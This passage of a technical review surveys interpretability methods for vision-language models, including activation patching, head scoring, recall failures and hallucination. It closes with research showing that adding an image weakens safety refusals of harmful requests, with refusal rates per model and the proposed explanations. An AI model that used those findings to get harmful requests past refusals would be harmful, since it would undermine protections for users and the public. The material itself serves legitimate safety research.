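recovery = (D_patched − D_corrupted) / (D_clean − D_corrupted)

D is the model's score for one answer minus its score for the other. The clean run supplies the vector, and the corrupted run receives it. If D is 6 in the Eiffel Tower run, −4 in the Colosseum run and 1 after patching, then patching has recovered 5 of the 10 points between the two runs, or 50 percent. Unlike a probe, patching tests whether changing the vector changes the answer.

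Patching is expensive, because it takes a separate run for each layer and position, as *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) points out. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, testing each of the 576 visual tokens at each of the 32 layers would take 18,432 extra runs for a single pair of images. A gradient approximation called attribution patching is much cheaper:

effect ≈ (h_clean − h_corrupted) · ∂D/∂h

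The vector h is what the researcher would replace, and the derivative measures how strongly D responds to small changes in h. One backward pass gives the derivatives for every position and layer. Schwettmann and colleagues used the same idea to find neurons in GPT-J, with zero in place of the second run's value.

The approximation assumes that the effect of a small change can be scaled up to a large one. In the example with three parts, slightly weakening A has no effect as long as B is working, so the gradient method would miss A, just as single ablation does. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) groups the methods by technique: direct changes to parts, gradients, and linear approximations such as COAR.

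Even exact patching doesn't isolate one part's contribution. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that the usual patching score also includes interactions with other parts of the model, so it depends on their state. These interactions grow with the distance between the original vector and the copied one, and are negligible when the model is nearly linear between the two.

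Activation patching also does not trace a behavior to particular weights. *Weight Patching* (2026) notes that activation patching identifies where information takes effect during a run, which may be a place that only collects or forwards it. The weights that produce the information may be in an earlier layer.

### Scoring attention heads in vision-language models

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models*, adapted COAR to ten models from the LLaVA, InternVL2.5 and Qwen2-VL families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. They asked each model to name the main object in a photograph and scored the attention heads of its backbone by how much image information they passed to the text.

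Ablating one head at a time revealed little. In 80 percent of cases, no single head in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 accounted for more than 5 percent of the answer's score. Kim and colleagues suspected that other heads compensate for a missing one. For each photograph, they therefore ran 10,000 trials, ablating a random 75 percent of the heads each time, and fitted a linear equation to the results. In every model, these equations explained more than 77 percent of the variation on average.

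The important heads were mostly in the middle and later layers, and a head's score had no clear relation to how much it attended to the image. This matters for auditors because attention maps are a popular way to guess which parts of a model use an image, and they take little compute. The scores also changed little when the researchers reworded the question for LLaVA-1.5, with an average similarity of at least 0.91.

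The researchers had to remove far more heads to destroy an answer's score than they had to keep to preserve most of it. They take this as a sign of redundancy, which increased with model size. A short list of heads that are enough to produce an answer therefore doesn't include all the heads that contribute to it.

Scoring one photograph with LLaVA-1.5 took 0.81 hours on a graphics card, or about 160 hours for 200 photographs. Kim and colleagues scored only heads in the backbone, so their results can't show whether the encoder or the adapter contributed more to an answer.

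### Learning a ranking

*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) trains the scores directly. At each step, the method picks a random number k, keeps roughly the k highest-ranked parts working normally and shifts the others toward the values they had on a different input. It then adjusts the scores so that the kept parts better preserve the original answer. This produces one ranking that researchers can cut off at any length.

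On a public benchmark with text-only models of up to 8 billion parameters, the method scored 5.6 and the runner-up 1.95. The benchmark measures how much of the full model's preference for the right answer remains when only the top-ranked parts work normally, averaged over different cutoffs. A value of 1 at some cutoff means the kept parts have the same preference as the full model. Scores can be far above 1 because a ranking can leave out the parts that work against the answer. Arora and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and add a second measure. A selection of parts with a much stronger preference for the right answer than the full model is good for finding influential parts, but it does not faithfully reproduce what the model does.

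The method also works on weights. When Arora and colleagues restored 1 percent of the weights of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to their values before instruction training, the model stopped refusing requests but kept its other capabilities. Comparing a module with its earlier version in this way gives better evidence of where a behavior came from than ablation does, because it tests what a particular stage of training changed.

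### Ablated vectors outside the normal range

Setting a part's weights to zero does not remove that part from a network. Shah and colleagues point out that the later layers still receive an input, which may differ from anything they normally get. Kim and colleagues reduced this problem by replacing image information with averages over 100 other photographs instead of zeros.

Patching can also produce vectors unlike those the model normally produces, even though it copies real values. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple geometric example. Suppose all the normal vectors lie within a circle of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the circle, at a distance of r√2 from the center. The researchers measured similar departures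 in real language models for several common methods.

Such a departure is harmless if it doesn't affect the next layer's output. For a layer that multiplies its input h by a matrix W, adding v to the input has no effect if Wv = 0, since W(h + v) = Wh. But an unusual vector can activate a pathway that the network never uses on real inputs. The answer may then change as the researcher predicted, but for a reason unrelated to how the network normally works.

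In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether researchers could detect this. They planted hidden pathways in four language models of 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, and Liu and Chen could switch them off to see which interventions depended on them.

On a task about "he" and "she", two common measures of how far a patched vector was from normal ones did worse than chance at identifying the successes that depended on a planted pathway. A better test was to hold the later neurons within their normal ranges and see how much of the effect disappeared. This worked well when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside those ranges, but it was unreliable when only the combination of values was abnormal.

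In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions relied on individual neurons outside their normal ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30 percent for one method that searches for an effective direction while avoiding the obvious ones. Ordinary patching therefore seems safer than an optimized search, although the test can't rule out pathways made of neurons within their normal ranges.

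### What changes in a system of modules

Shah and colleagues tested COAR on single networks, and none of the studies above scored the parts of an encoder, an adapter and a backbone together. The problems below are inferred from how such systems work, not from experiments.

Abnormal vectors are probably a bigger problem at a boundary between modules than inside a single network. The layers of a single network train together, but in a system like LLaVA the encoder stayed frozen, so the adapter and the backbone learned only from its intact output. If a researcher ablates 5 percent of the encoder and the system then answers incorrectly, the ablated parts may have carried information needed for the answer, or the backbone may be unable to process the damaged visual tokens. A correct answer is ambiguous too, because the stitching experiments showed that networks can classify correctly from abnormal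 vectors. Replacing vectors with those from another real picture is safer than setting them to zero, though a mixture of two pictures can still be abnormal.

The scores of different modules are also hard to compare. Zeroing a filter in an encoder and zeroing an attention head in a backbone are different interventions, and one may be more destructive. A module's total score also depends on how finely the researcher divides it. Suppose an adapter has 100 parts with an average score of 0.05, and a backbone has 10,000 parts with an average score of 0.001. The adapter's parts score 50 times as high on average, but the backbone's total is twice as large, 10 against 5. Neither the average nor the total shows which module is more responsible for the behavior.

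Early modules can look decisive simply because everything passes through them. If a researcher copies all the visual tokens from one picture's run into another's, the backbone receives exactly the input it would get for the first picture, so recovery is always 100 percent. Copying the encoder's entire output has the same result. These perfect scores follow from the system's layout and are not evidence that the adapter or the encoder caused an error.

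A narrow change with a predictable effect, like the one suggested earlier for the misread chart, avoids this. The researcher could copy only the visual tokens that cover the 2021 bar and check that answers about the other bar stay the same. Comparing parts within one module is also safer than comparing totals across modules.

### Where written text enters the backbone

Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Where Vision Becomes Text*, looked for the layers at which a backbone begins to use text that appears in a picture. They took everyday photographs containing signs, labels and screens, and made a copy of each in which image-editing software had painted over the text. They ran both versions through five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and subtracted the vectors at each backbone layer:

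Δh = h(original) − h(text removed)

Using 315 photographs, they calculated the principal directions of these differences. In one layer of Qwen3-VL-4B, a single direction accounted for 72.9 percent of the variation. They then removed the strongest directions from the vectors at a chosen layer while the model answered questions about text in other pictures:

h_new = h − Σ (h · p_i) p_i

Each p_i is one of the directions, with length 1. This method ablates selected directions and, unlike activation patching, copies nothing from another run. A large drop in accuracy means the model depended on those directions at that layer. For each of three kinds of picture, the table gives the layer with the largest drop and, in brackets, the size of that drop in percentage points. The directions always came from the everyday photographs.

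| Model | Backbone layers | Everyday photographs | OCRBench (mixed text) | Infographics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 36 | 18 (69.6) | 30 (30.8) | 4 (22.0) |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 28 | 26 (62.4) | 26 (20.0) | 26 (72.0) |
| Phi-4 | 32 | 8 (44.3) | 1 (4.0) | 10 (18.0) |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 36 | 2 (75.3) | 2 (69.0) | 17 (29.0) |

On the everyday photographs, text mattered most around the middle of Qwen3-VL-4B's backbone and much earlier in Phi-4 and InternVL3.5. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL was most sensitive at layer 17 of 36, close to where the 4-billion-parameter version was. Steinberg and Gal think the systems differ because of how they pass visual information to the backbone. Phi-4 and InternVL3.5 supply all of it at the backbone's input, while Qwen3-VL also feeds vectors from several depths of its encoder into the first few backbone layers.

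This explanation is plausible but weakly supported. The three families also differ in their encoders and training. Qwen3-VL-2B has the same design as the larger Qwen3-VL models but was most sensitive near its last layer. The best layer for Qwen3-VL-4B changed from 18 to 30 or 4 depending on the pictures, so "the layer where text enters" seems to depend on the task as well as the model.

The directions do seem to concern text. When the researchers painted over random areas without text, removing the resulting directions lowered text-reading accuracy by only 0.1 points. Removing five text directions at layers 17 to 19 of Qwen3-VL-4B left other abilities nearly intact. Object-counting accuracy rose from 91.4 to 95.7 percent, and accuracy on spatial questions fell by 2 points. The model could therefore still process images and write answers.

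In InternVL3.5, by contrast, removing a single direction at layer 2 lowered accuracy on spatial questions from 69.2 to 25.0 percent, so removing it damaged vision in general. Removing five directions at layers 19 to 22 lowered text reading by 73.2 points, almost as much as the layer 2 removal did, but lowered accuracy on the spatial questions by only 3.7 points. Information that enters early still has to pass through the later layers, so the size of a drop can't establish where the information entered.

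Steinberg and Gal intervened only in the backbone. An encoder may already have recognized a word that the backbone first uses at layer 18, so a late layer in these results does not mean that the backbone recognized the word.

### Tracing the color of a blue banana

In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) used activation patching on pictures of objects in unusual colors, such as a blue banana. They stored a model's vectors for the normal yellow banana and copied them into its run on the blue one at a single backbone layer, chosen separately for each model. They tested 100 pictures in each of nine models, the largest with 72 billion parameters.

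| Positions copied | Answers that changed from the color shown to the usual color |
|---|---|
| All | 60–84% |
| Image only | 51–84% |
| Text only | 0–2% |
| Last position only | 0–1% |

The later layers compute the answer only from the vectors they receive. If a researcher replaces all of those vectors, the rest of the run is identical to the run on the yellow banana, whichever layer the researcher chose. The layout of the network guarantees this effect, as it does when a researcher copies every visual token at a boundary. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues take the first row as proof that the chosen layer affects the answer, but the 60 to 84 percent mostly reflects how often a model named the right color for both pictures.

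At the chosen layers, copying only the text positions had almost no effect on the color in the answer, so the later layers must still have been taking the color from the image positions. In Qwen2-VL-7B, copying only the image positions changed 57 percent of the answers, compared with 82 percent for all positions, which suggests that some of the color information had already moved to the text positions. In the three largest models, the image positions accounted for the whole effect. Researchers who study text-only models often patch just the last position, which would have missed almost all of the effect here.

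Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also tried to make the models rely more on the picture by adding a fixed direction to the vectors at every position. In InternVL2, this raised accuracy by 3.4 points at layer 3 but by at most 0.3 points at the layer where the color in the picture overtakes the usual color as the model's preferred answer. An auditor who tried only that later layer might have wrongly concluded that this method could not correct the backbone.

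## Was a wrong answer a failure to see or a failure to recall?

Scores for layers and heads are usually averages over many pictures, so they don't explain a particular wrong answer. Suppose a user shows a system a photograph of Stonehenge and asks which English county it is in, and the system answers "Kent" instead of "Wiltshire". The system may have failed to recognize the monument, or it may have recognized it but never learned where it is. It may also have learned the location but be unable to retrieve it from a photograph. In that case, it should answer correctly once the user types the name "Stonehenge".

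### The same question with a name and with a photograph

*Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) introduces a dataset, PopVQA, to study this last kind of failure. It has 15,395 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, paintings and brand logos, with at least two factual questions about each subject. Each question has two versions, one that names the subject ("Who is the spouse of Robin Williams?") and one that refers to the picture ("Who is the spouse of the subject of this image?"). The researchers first asked each model to name the subject and kept only the subjects it named correctly.

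| Model | Subjects recognized | Correct with name | Correct with photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 925 | 45.3% | 27.6% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B, CLIP encoder | 844 | 37.8% | 21.6% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B, SigLIP encoder | 660 | 37.7% | 20.1% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 1,286 | 65.6% | 53.4% |
| Qwen2-VL | 3,143 | 47.6% | 43.3% |

All five models did worse with the photograph, by 4 to 18 points. Each model answered questions about a different set of subjects, so the gap within a row means more than the differences between rows. The two LLaVA-MORE systems started from the same language model, and their gaps were nearly equal, which suggests the choice between these two encoders made little difference. When the researchers asked for a spouse, parent or child, a common mistake was to give the subject's own name. In those cases the model had evidently recognized the person but did not name the relative.

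Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, selected their questions more strictly. They kept a question only if the model could identify the object, could answer when given both the picture and the name, and could not answer when given neither. On these questions, seven models averaged 84.7 percent with the name and an uninformative picture, but 42.1 percent with the real picture and no name. The selection inflates the higher figure, because the models had already answered every remaining question correctly when given the name and the picture. It does not explain why they failed on more than half of the questions when given only a picture of an object they could identify.

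The gap was widest for arithmetic with handwritten digits. Models were right 98.7 percent of the time when the digit appeared in the text, and 31.3 percent of the time when they had to read it from the picture, as in "the digit in the image + 17 =". This task needs no fact about a person or place, so the difficulty is not limited to looking up facts.

### Recognition that comes too late

A leading explanation is that the backbone recognizes what is in a photograph too late to look up facts about it. When a language model processes the typed word "Stonehenge", its early layers add information associated with the name, such as the county. Later layers then carry the relevant fact to the position where the model writes its answer. With a photograph, the backbone may recognize the monument only in its middle layers, and the signal can't go back to the earlier layers that look up facts.

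The idea comes from research on text-only models. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) examined two-step questions, where the model must identify an unnamed person or thing and then recall a fact about it. It found that some failures occur because the model completes the first step in layers that no longer contain the information needed for the second.

To find out when a vision-language model recognizes a subject, Cohen and colleagues showed LLaVA-1.5-7B two pictures in separate runs, such as one of LeBron James and one of the Spotify logo, and asked it to name the subject. At a chosen layer, they replaced the vectors at all the image positions in one run with those from the other. The text positions kept their original vectors, so the answer would not necessarily change.

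When the two pictures showed different types of subject, replacing the vectors at any layer up to 14 made the model name the new subject every time. When the vectors were replaced at about layer 20 of 32 or later, the original subject prevailed. The text positions must therefore have received the decisive information about the subject in the middle of the backbone. In LLaVA-MORE, the change came at around layer 17 with SigLIP and layer 24 with CLIP. In these runs the model only had to name the subject, and the timing could differ when it has to recall a fact.

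Another experiment counts against a simple version of the explanation. Cohen and colleagues froze the image vectors at an early layer and supplied the same vectors to every layer up to about the 20th. When they froze the vectors from the start, LLaVA-MORE still recognized almost half of its subjects with SigLIP and over 30 percent with CLIP. If late recognition caused the gap, the gap should be smaller for subjects the model can recognize from early vectors. Instead, the gap was slightly larger for those subjects, at 18.2 points against 15.4 with CLIP and 18.3 against 17.0 with SigLIP. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a subject's identity is available early at the image positions but does not reach the question's positions until the middle layers.

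### Comparing systems with their original language models

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, tested the explanation on more models. They compared 14 vision-language models with the language models they were built on, using 1,000 questions about Wikipedia pictures for each. The vision-language model received the picture, and the language model received the subject's name. As in PopVQA, a question counted only if the vision-language model could identify the subject. Eleven of the 14 vision-language models did worse than their language models. The last two columns of the table give the scores when the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning before the answer.

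| System | Language model, name | System, picture | Language model, reasoning | System, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41% | 23% | 46% | 28% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30% | 19% | 35% | 18% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44% | 28% | 45% | 37% |
| Pixtral-12B | 41% | 36% | 45% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30% | 28% | 35% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40% | 40% | 41% | 46% |

As with speech models, joint training may have erased facts from the backbone, or the backbone may still contain them but fail to retrieve them when given a picture. Cohen and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by asking the same trained system both versions of each question. The LLaVA-1.5 rows have another problem, because Venhoff and colleagues compared these systems with the chat version of Llama 2, but LLaVA-1.5's backbone is Vicuna. LLaVA-MORE does not have this problem, and it showed the largest drop.

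Venhoff and colleagues used attribution patching, the gradient approximation described in the previous section, to see which layers mattered. With typed names, every language model relied on early layers at the name's position and on middle-to-late layers at the end of the question. With pictures, the LLaVA systems relied only on the middle-to-late layers, while Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B relied on both groups. Probes on the question's positions gave a matching result. They could not reliably identify the pictured object in the LLaVA systems until the middle-to-late layers, but they could in Gemma and Qwen from the earliest layers.

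The probes read only the question's positions, so they don't show that recognition itself was late. Krojer and colleagues found that most visual tokens resembled relevant words before any layer of the backbone had processed them. Together with the freezing experiment, this finding makes slow transfer of information from the image to the question at least as plausible as slow recognition.

Venhoff and colleagues also tried to repair the failures. For each of three LLaVA systems, they took 100 questions that the system had answered wrongly from a picture but its language model had answered correctly from the typed name. They then copied the language model's early-layer output for the name into the system's run on the picture. This corrected 35 percent of the answers on average, compared with 16 percent when they copied the output to random positions.

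The comparison favors the main method, which used the position where the copied vectors seemed likely to push the answer furthest toward the language model's answer, which was correct for all these questions. The copied vectors also came from the layers that look up facts, so they may already have contained the answer. The experiment shows that the later layers could use this information when it was present, but it doesn't show why the information was missing.

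Back-patching, a method from *Hopping Too Late*, tests the timing more directly. It copies a system's own vectors from later layers into earlier ones, so that the fact can be looked up there on a second pass. This often worked in text-only models, but in the LLaVA systems it corrected only 13 percent of the answers, fewer than copying the language model's output to random positions did. The failure isn't conclusive either, because in LLaVA-1.5-7B the copied vectors came from layers 6 to 16, where the question's positions may not yet have received the subject's identity.

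If the explanation is right, reasoning step by step should help, because a system that writes "Stonehenge" can then process the name as text. Pixtral-12B rose from 36 to 48 percent and overtook its language model, and LLaVA-1.5-13B closed more than half of its gap. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 15 points despite having almost no gap to close, so reasoning must also help in other ways.

### Sorting individual errors

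In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) developed a procedure that assigns each answer to one of five outcomes. They applied it to four vision-language models from the Gemma 3, Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and Llama 3.2 families, using questions from PopVQA and questions about plants and animals from the iNaturalist collection.

They first removed questions that a model might answer without the picture. Yes/no questions and questions that offered alternatives went out immediately. For the rest, the researchers measured a blind baseline with a white canvas in place of the picture, and dropped a question if any of the four models still answered it correctly. This left 4,863 questions from PopVQA and 2,116 from iNaturalist. They then tested each model separately:

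1. **Recognition.** The researchers ask whether the picture shows the correct subject, then repeat the question with three wrong names of the same kind. For Stonehenge, these would be three other landmarks. The model has to say yes to the correct name and no to all the others. If it fails, the outcome is "unknown entity".
2. **Degradation.** To get examples of poor visual evidence, the researchers take pictures that the model recognized and add blur, noise, compression and lower resolution in four increasingly severe levels. The first version in which the model no longer recognizes the subject becomes a "visual-evidence failure".
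3. **The original question.** If the model recognized the undamaged picture, it now gets the factual question without the name. A correct answer is a "success".
4. **The question with the name.** After a wrong answer, the researchers put the name into the question and leave the picture in place. If the model now answers correctly, the outcome is "unrecallable fact". If it is still wrong, the outcome is "unknown fact".

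The table gives the range across the four models. It leaves out visual-evidence failures because the researchers produced those themselves.

| Outcome | PopVQA | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|
| Success | up to 34.9% | up to 20.8% |
| Unknown entity | 9.2–22.7% | 6.4–26.4% |
| Unrecallable fact | 14.4–21.0% | 13.0–21.3% |
| Unknown fact | 36.8–37.7% | 50.7–63.8% |

Models therefore often failed to connect a picture with a fact they knew, but this was not the main problem. In most cases where a model recognized the subject but answered wrongly, supplying the name did not help. Success rates were low partly because the white canvas test had removed the questions that were easiest to guess.

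### How far to trust the labels

A model guessing at random would pass all four recognition questions only once in 16 attempts, so lucky guesses are a minor problem. Imprecise recognition is a bigger problem. The wrong names for an animal come from the same broad group, such as mammals, so a model that recognizes an animal only as "some kind of deer" could accept the right species of deer and reject a bear, a whale and a bat. If it then fails the factual question but answers correctly when given the exact name, the procedure labels the error "unrecallable fact", although the model never identified the species. Vo and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Cohen and colleagues' test is stricter, because the model has to produce the name itself.

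The label "unknown fact" is also uncertain. It means the model failed on both versions of the question, which could happen because the wording was difficult or the picture was distracting. Vo and colleagues say that their labels describe behavior under the test and don't establish whether the model's weights contain a fact.

The outcomes also don't correspond to modules. A model can fail to recognize an entity because the encoder missed a detail, but Chandhok and colleagues' probes identified dog breeds far better from LLaVA-1.5's encoder than from its backbone, so for such pictures a recognition failure would more likely arise in the backbone. An adapter whose output more closely resembled typed names might prevent a failure to recall a fact, even though that failure seems to arise in the backbone.

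An error caused by a missing fact comes closest to being attributable to a single module, because the language backbone learned most of its facts from text. But joint training may have damaged the backbone's knowledge of that fact, so an auditor should also ask the original language model the same question, with the subject named in text.

### Predicting the outcome before the answer

Vo and colleagues also trained probes to predict the outcome from a model's internal vectors before the model wrote anything. They scored the probes by PR-AUC, which measures how well a probe ranks cases of one kind above the others. A perfect ranking scores 100, and a random ranking scores about the percentage of cases that are of that kind. For each decision, the table gives the best average among the probes that work before the answer.

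| Decision | Probe | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Recognized or unrecognized entity | 86.7 | 74.5 |
| Unknown entity or degraded picture | 97.0 | 31.4 |
| Right or wrong answer after recognition | 62.7 | 29.6 |
| Unknown or unrecallable fact | 53.5 | 49.8 |

Vectors from the image positions worked best for the decisions about recognition and picture quality, and vectors from the end of the question worked best for the other two. The score of 97.0 for picture quality is less impressive than it looks because only the degraded pictures contained artificial blur and noise, so a probe could do well by detecting blur without detecting whether the subject was still recognizable. When the researchers trained the probes on PopVQA and tested them on iNaturalist, the score for picture quality fell to 84.9 and the score for recognition to 74.7.

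The probes barely separated unknown facts from unrecallable ones, the distinction that matters most for telling a lack of knowledge from a failure to retrieve it. The size of the margin is also doubtful. A random score of 49.8 implies that the two outcomes were about equally common in the test, but the published shares show clearly more unknown facts than unrecallable ones. Vo and colleagues call the signal weak and do not claim a reliable separation.

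Ashok and colleagues had more success with a simpler task. Their probes predicted with over 92 percent accuracy whether a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model would fail to connect a picture with a fact it had learned. They had already removed the cases in which the model did not recognize the object or could not answer when given its name, so the probes did not have to distinguish missing facts from inaccessible ones.

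### What the repair experiment shows

Vo and colleagues then used the predicted outcome for each question to choose a repair, which GPT-5 carried out. For a visual-evidence failure, GPT-5 produced a clearer version of the picture. For an unknown entity, it identified and briefly described the subject. For an unknown fact, it supplied one to three relevant facts. For an unrecallable fact, it only rewrote the question to include the name that the original model had given the subject. The original model then answered again.

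Accuracy rose by 30.8 to 39.3 points across the eight combinations of model and dataset. The largest gain was on iNaturalist, where the Qwen3 model went from 6.3 to 45.6 percent. But GPT-5 is a stronger model, and the facts and descriptions it supplied could contain the answer, which would raise accuracy even if the diagnosis were wrong. In most cases, the largest share of the gain came from the questions for which GPT-5 supplied facts.

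Vo and colleagues could separate the two effects by assigning the same four repairs to questions at random, in the same proportions, and measuring how much of the gain remained. They could also give every question GPT-5's facts, whatever the predicted outcome. They report neither comparison, so the gain shows that the repairs helped but not that the diagnoses were right.

The repair for unrecallable facts is more informative, because GPT-5 added no knowledge of its own. An improvement there means the original model could name the subject and could answer once the name was in the question. But without a control, we can't tell whether using the probes to choose those questions worked better than choosing at random.

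### Objects that are not in the picture

The same dispute about seeing and knowing arises in object hallucination, when a model describes an object that is not there. The encoder may have produced misleading vectors, or the backbone may have added an object that is likely in context, such as a fork beside a plate.

Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *NoLan*, attribute wrong answers to the backbone's priors. They took LLaVA-1.5's wrong answers to yes/no questions about objects and tested whether its CLIP encoder could get the same questions right. They used CLIP's matching text encoder to compare each picture with the phrase "A photo of a [object]", and this check was right 83 percent of the time.

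The figure is weak evidence about invented objects. The published precision and recall imply that about 82 percent of the errors in this sample were objects that LLaVA had overlooked, so always answering that the object was present would have done almost as well as the encoder check. They also imply that when LLaVA had invented an object, the check wrongly accepted it about 85 percent of the time.

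Ren and colleagues also found that LLaVA's wrong answers were closer to what its language model predicted without the picture than its right answers were. That would happen if the language model ignored good visual information, but also if the encoder supplied too little and the language model had to guess.

*Beyond Language Priors* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents the opposite case, based on changes to the visual side of LLaVA-1.5-7B. The unmodified system was 84.2 percent accurate on questions about whether objects were present. Accuracy fell to 73.9 percent with noise added to the pictures and to 82.2 percent with a weaker CLIP encoder, and rose to 86.4 percent with a SigLIP encoder. The paper concludes that the quality of visual features drives these errors. Accuracy certainly depends on that quality, but damaging a picture does not show why the system fails on undamaged ones.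 The paper also does not explain how the researchers fitted the adapter to each new encoder.

*DO-Bench* (2026) varies textual expectations and visual evidence separately. One set of tests keeps the picture the same and adds text that makes an object seem increasingly likely. Another improves the visual evidence in steps, from the full scene to a close crop of the object. A model that is swayed by the text is misled by expectations, while one that improves with the crop had trouble seeing the object. Models differed in which weakness they showed, so a single explanation for all invented objects is unlikely.

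The cause can also depend on what the model gets wrong. *When Visual Signals Mislead* (2026) examined questions about attributes that an object did not have, such as a wrong color or material. The picture's influence explained individual false "yes" answers better than the model's expectation without a picture did. That expectation predicted how often models wrongly accepted each color, but not each material.

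Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found that a model shown a blue banana, or another object in an unexpected color, can answer with the usual color even when it represents the shown color well. They measured the distance between a model's vectors for the blue banana and its vectors for a yellow one. In most of the ten models, the distance was about the same whether the model answered with the shown color or the usual color. In Qwen2-VL-7B, for example, it averaged 31.0 when the model gave the shown color and 30.5 when it gave the usual color. LLaVA-1.5-7B was an exception, with averages of 32.0 and 26.8, so weaker visual information may have contributed to its errors.

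Attention to the image is a poor way to decide between these causes. *HaloProbe* (2026) challenges the common assumption among researchers that a model attends less to the image when it invents an object. It reports that real objects tend to appear earlier in a caption and are mentioned more often, both of which affect attention scores. The difference in attention between real and invented objects largely disappeared when the comparison accounted for repetition, and at most caption positions the invented objects received more attention. *Seeing but Not Believing* also found that models often attend to the correct part of a picture and still answer wrongly.

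## Which module is responsible when safety training fails or a part has been tampered with?

Developers train most chat models to refuse harmful requests. A vision-language model built on one of these models often refuses less reliably when the input includes a picture, even if the request means the same thing. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MMAligner*, tested this with 972 harmful requests, each presented both as text alone and as text combined with a picture.

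| Model | Refused as text | Refused with picture |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 41.6% | 0.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 30.4% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82.0% | 49.8% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 76.2% | 49.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83.0% | 57.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.0% | 46.9% |

The models usually identified what the user wanted. Two AI judges found the same intent in both versions of nearly every request. When the four open models did not refuse, 83 to 98 percent of their answers addressed the harmful request at least in part.

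### Three explanations and four measurements

Researchers have proposed three explanations for why safety training fails in vision-language models. One is forgetting, in which multimodal training changes the backbone's weights and damages its ability to refuse. Another is displacement, in which the backbone can still refuse, but visual tokens push its internal vectors into a region where refusal training had no effect. The third is non-recognition, in which the encoder passes on the picture's content but the backbone does not recognize it as harmful.

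To separate them, a researcher can measure the refusal rate r for the same requests in four conditions: the original backbone with text (r₁), the full system with text (r₂), the full system with text and a blank image (r₃), and the full system with the content shown as an image (r₄). The total loss then splits into three parts:

r₁ − r₄ = (r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + (r₃ − r₄)

The first difference measures forgetting, because both conditions use only text. The second measures the effect of visual tokens that carry no content. If the four rates were 95, 90, 60 and 40 percent, forgetting would account for 5 of the 55 percentage points lost and the blank image for 30. The remaining 20 are harder to interpret, because a real picture may both displace the vectors further than a blank one and present content that the backbone fails to recognize. Each study below covers only two or three of the four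 conditions.

### Evidence for and against forgetting

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, trained Llama 2 Chat 7B on LLaVA's data after filtering out unsafe text and images. The original model gave harmful answers to 10.4 percent of harmful text requests, and the multimodal version to 54.4 percent. Both figures come from text-only requests, so they are good evidence of forgetting, and the filtering makes harmful training data an unlikely cause. For requests with images, the rate was 96.2 percent, but these came from different benchmarks.

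The model had also become more willing to answer in general. Its refusals of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, fell from 68.0 to 19.6 percent. An earlier study of three systems, *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow* (2024), likewise found that multimodal training made them more likely to give harmful answers than their backbones.

In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2024), LLaVA-7B gave unsafe answers to 1.9 percent of harmful requests as text alone, 56.9 percent with a blank image and 61.5 percent with the original image. Adding the blank image produced most of the increase. Forgetting cannot explain these results, because the weights were the same in all three conditions.

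The two results are compatible because the systems and the requests differed. They show why an auditor also needs the original backbone's score. *Text2VLM* (2025) found that LLaVA and VILA models already refused poorly on several datasets when the requests were plain text. Without the backbone's score, an auditor cannot tell whether such a weakness came from multimodal training or was there before.

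### Whether the backbone can still refuse

Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, argue for displacement. They trained probes to distinguish harmful from harmless requests inside LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4. The probes were about 90 percent accurate when captions replaced the pictures and about 65 percent accurate with the pictures. When probes trained on text were applied to harmful requests with pictures, they classified about 70 percent as safe. Displacement would produce these results, but so would non-recognition, because a probe cannot detect a sign of harm that the backbone never computed.

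Zhang, Li and colleagues intervened in the model instead. They used text requests to calculate the direction that leads from harmless requests to refused ones, then moved the vectors of harmless inputs with pictures along it. The four open models refused 68 to 92 percent of these inputs. Moving the vectors equally far in the opposite direction produced at most 8 percent refusals, and moving them in a perpendicular direction produced at most 18 percent. The researchers conclude that the refusal mechanism is intact and that harmful pictures fail to activate it. The experiment is good evidence that the mechanism is intact. It provides less evidence about why the pictures fail to activate it, because a model that refuses harmless inputs when their vectors are moved may still not recognize harmful ones.

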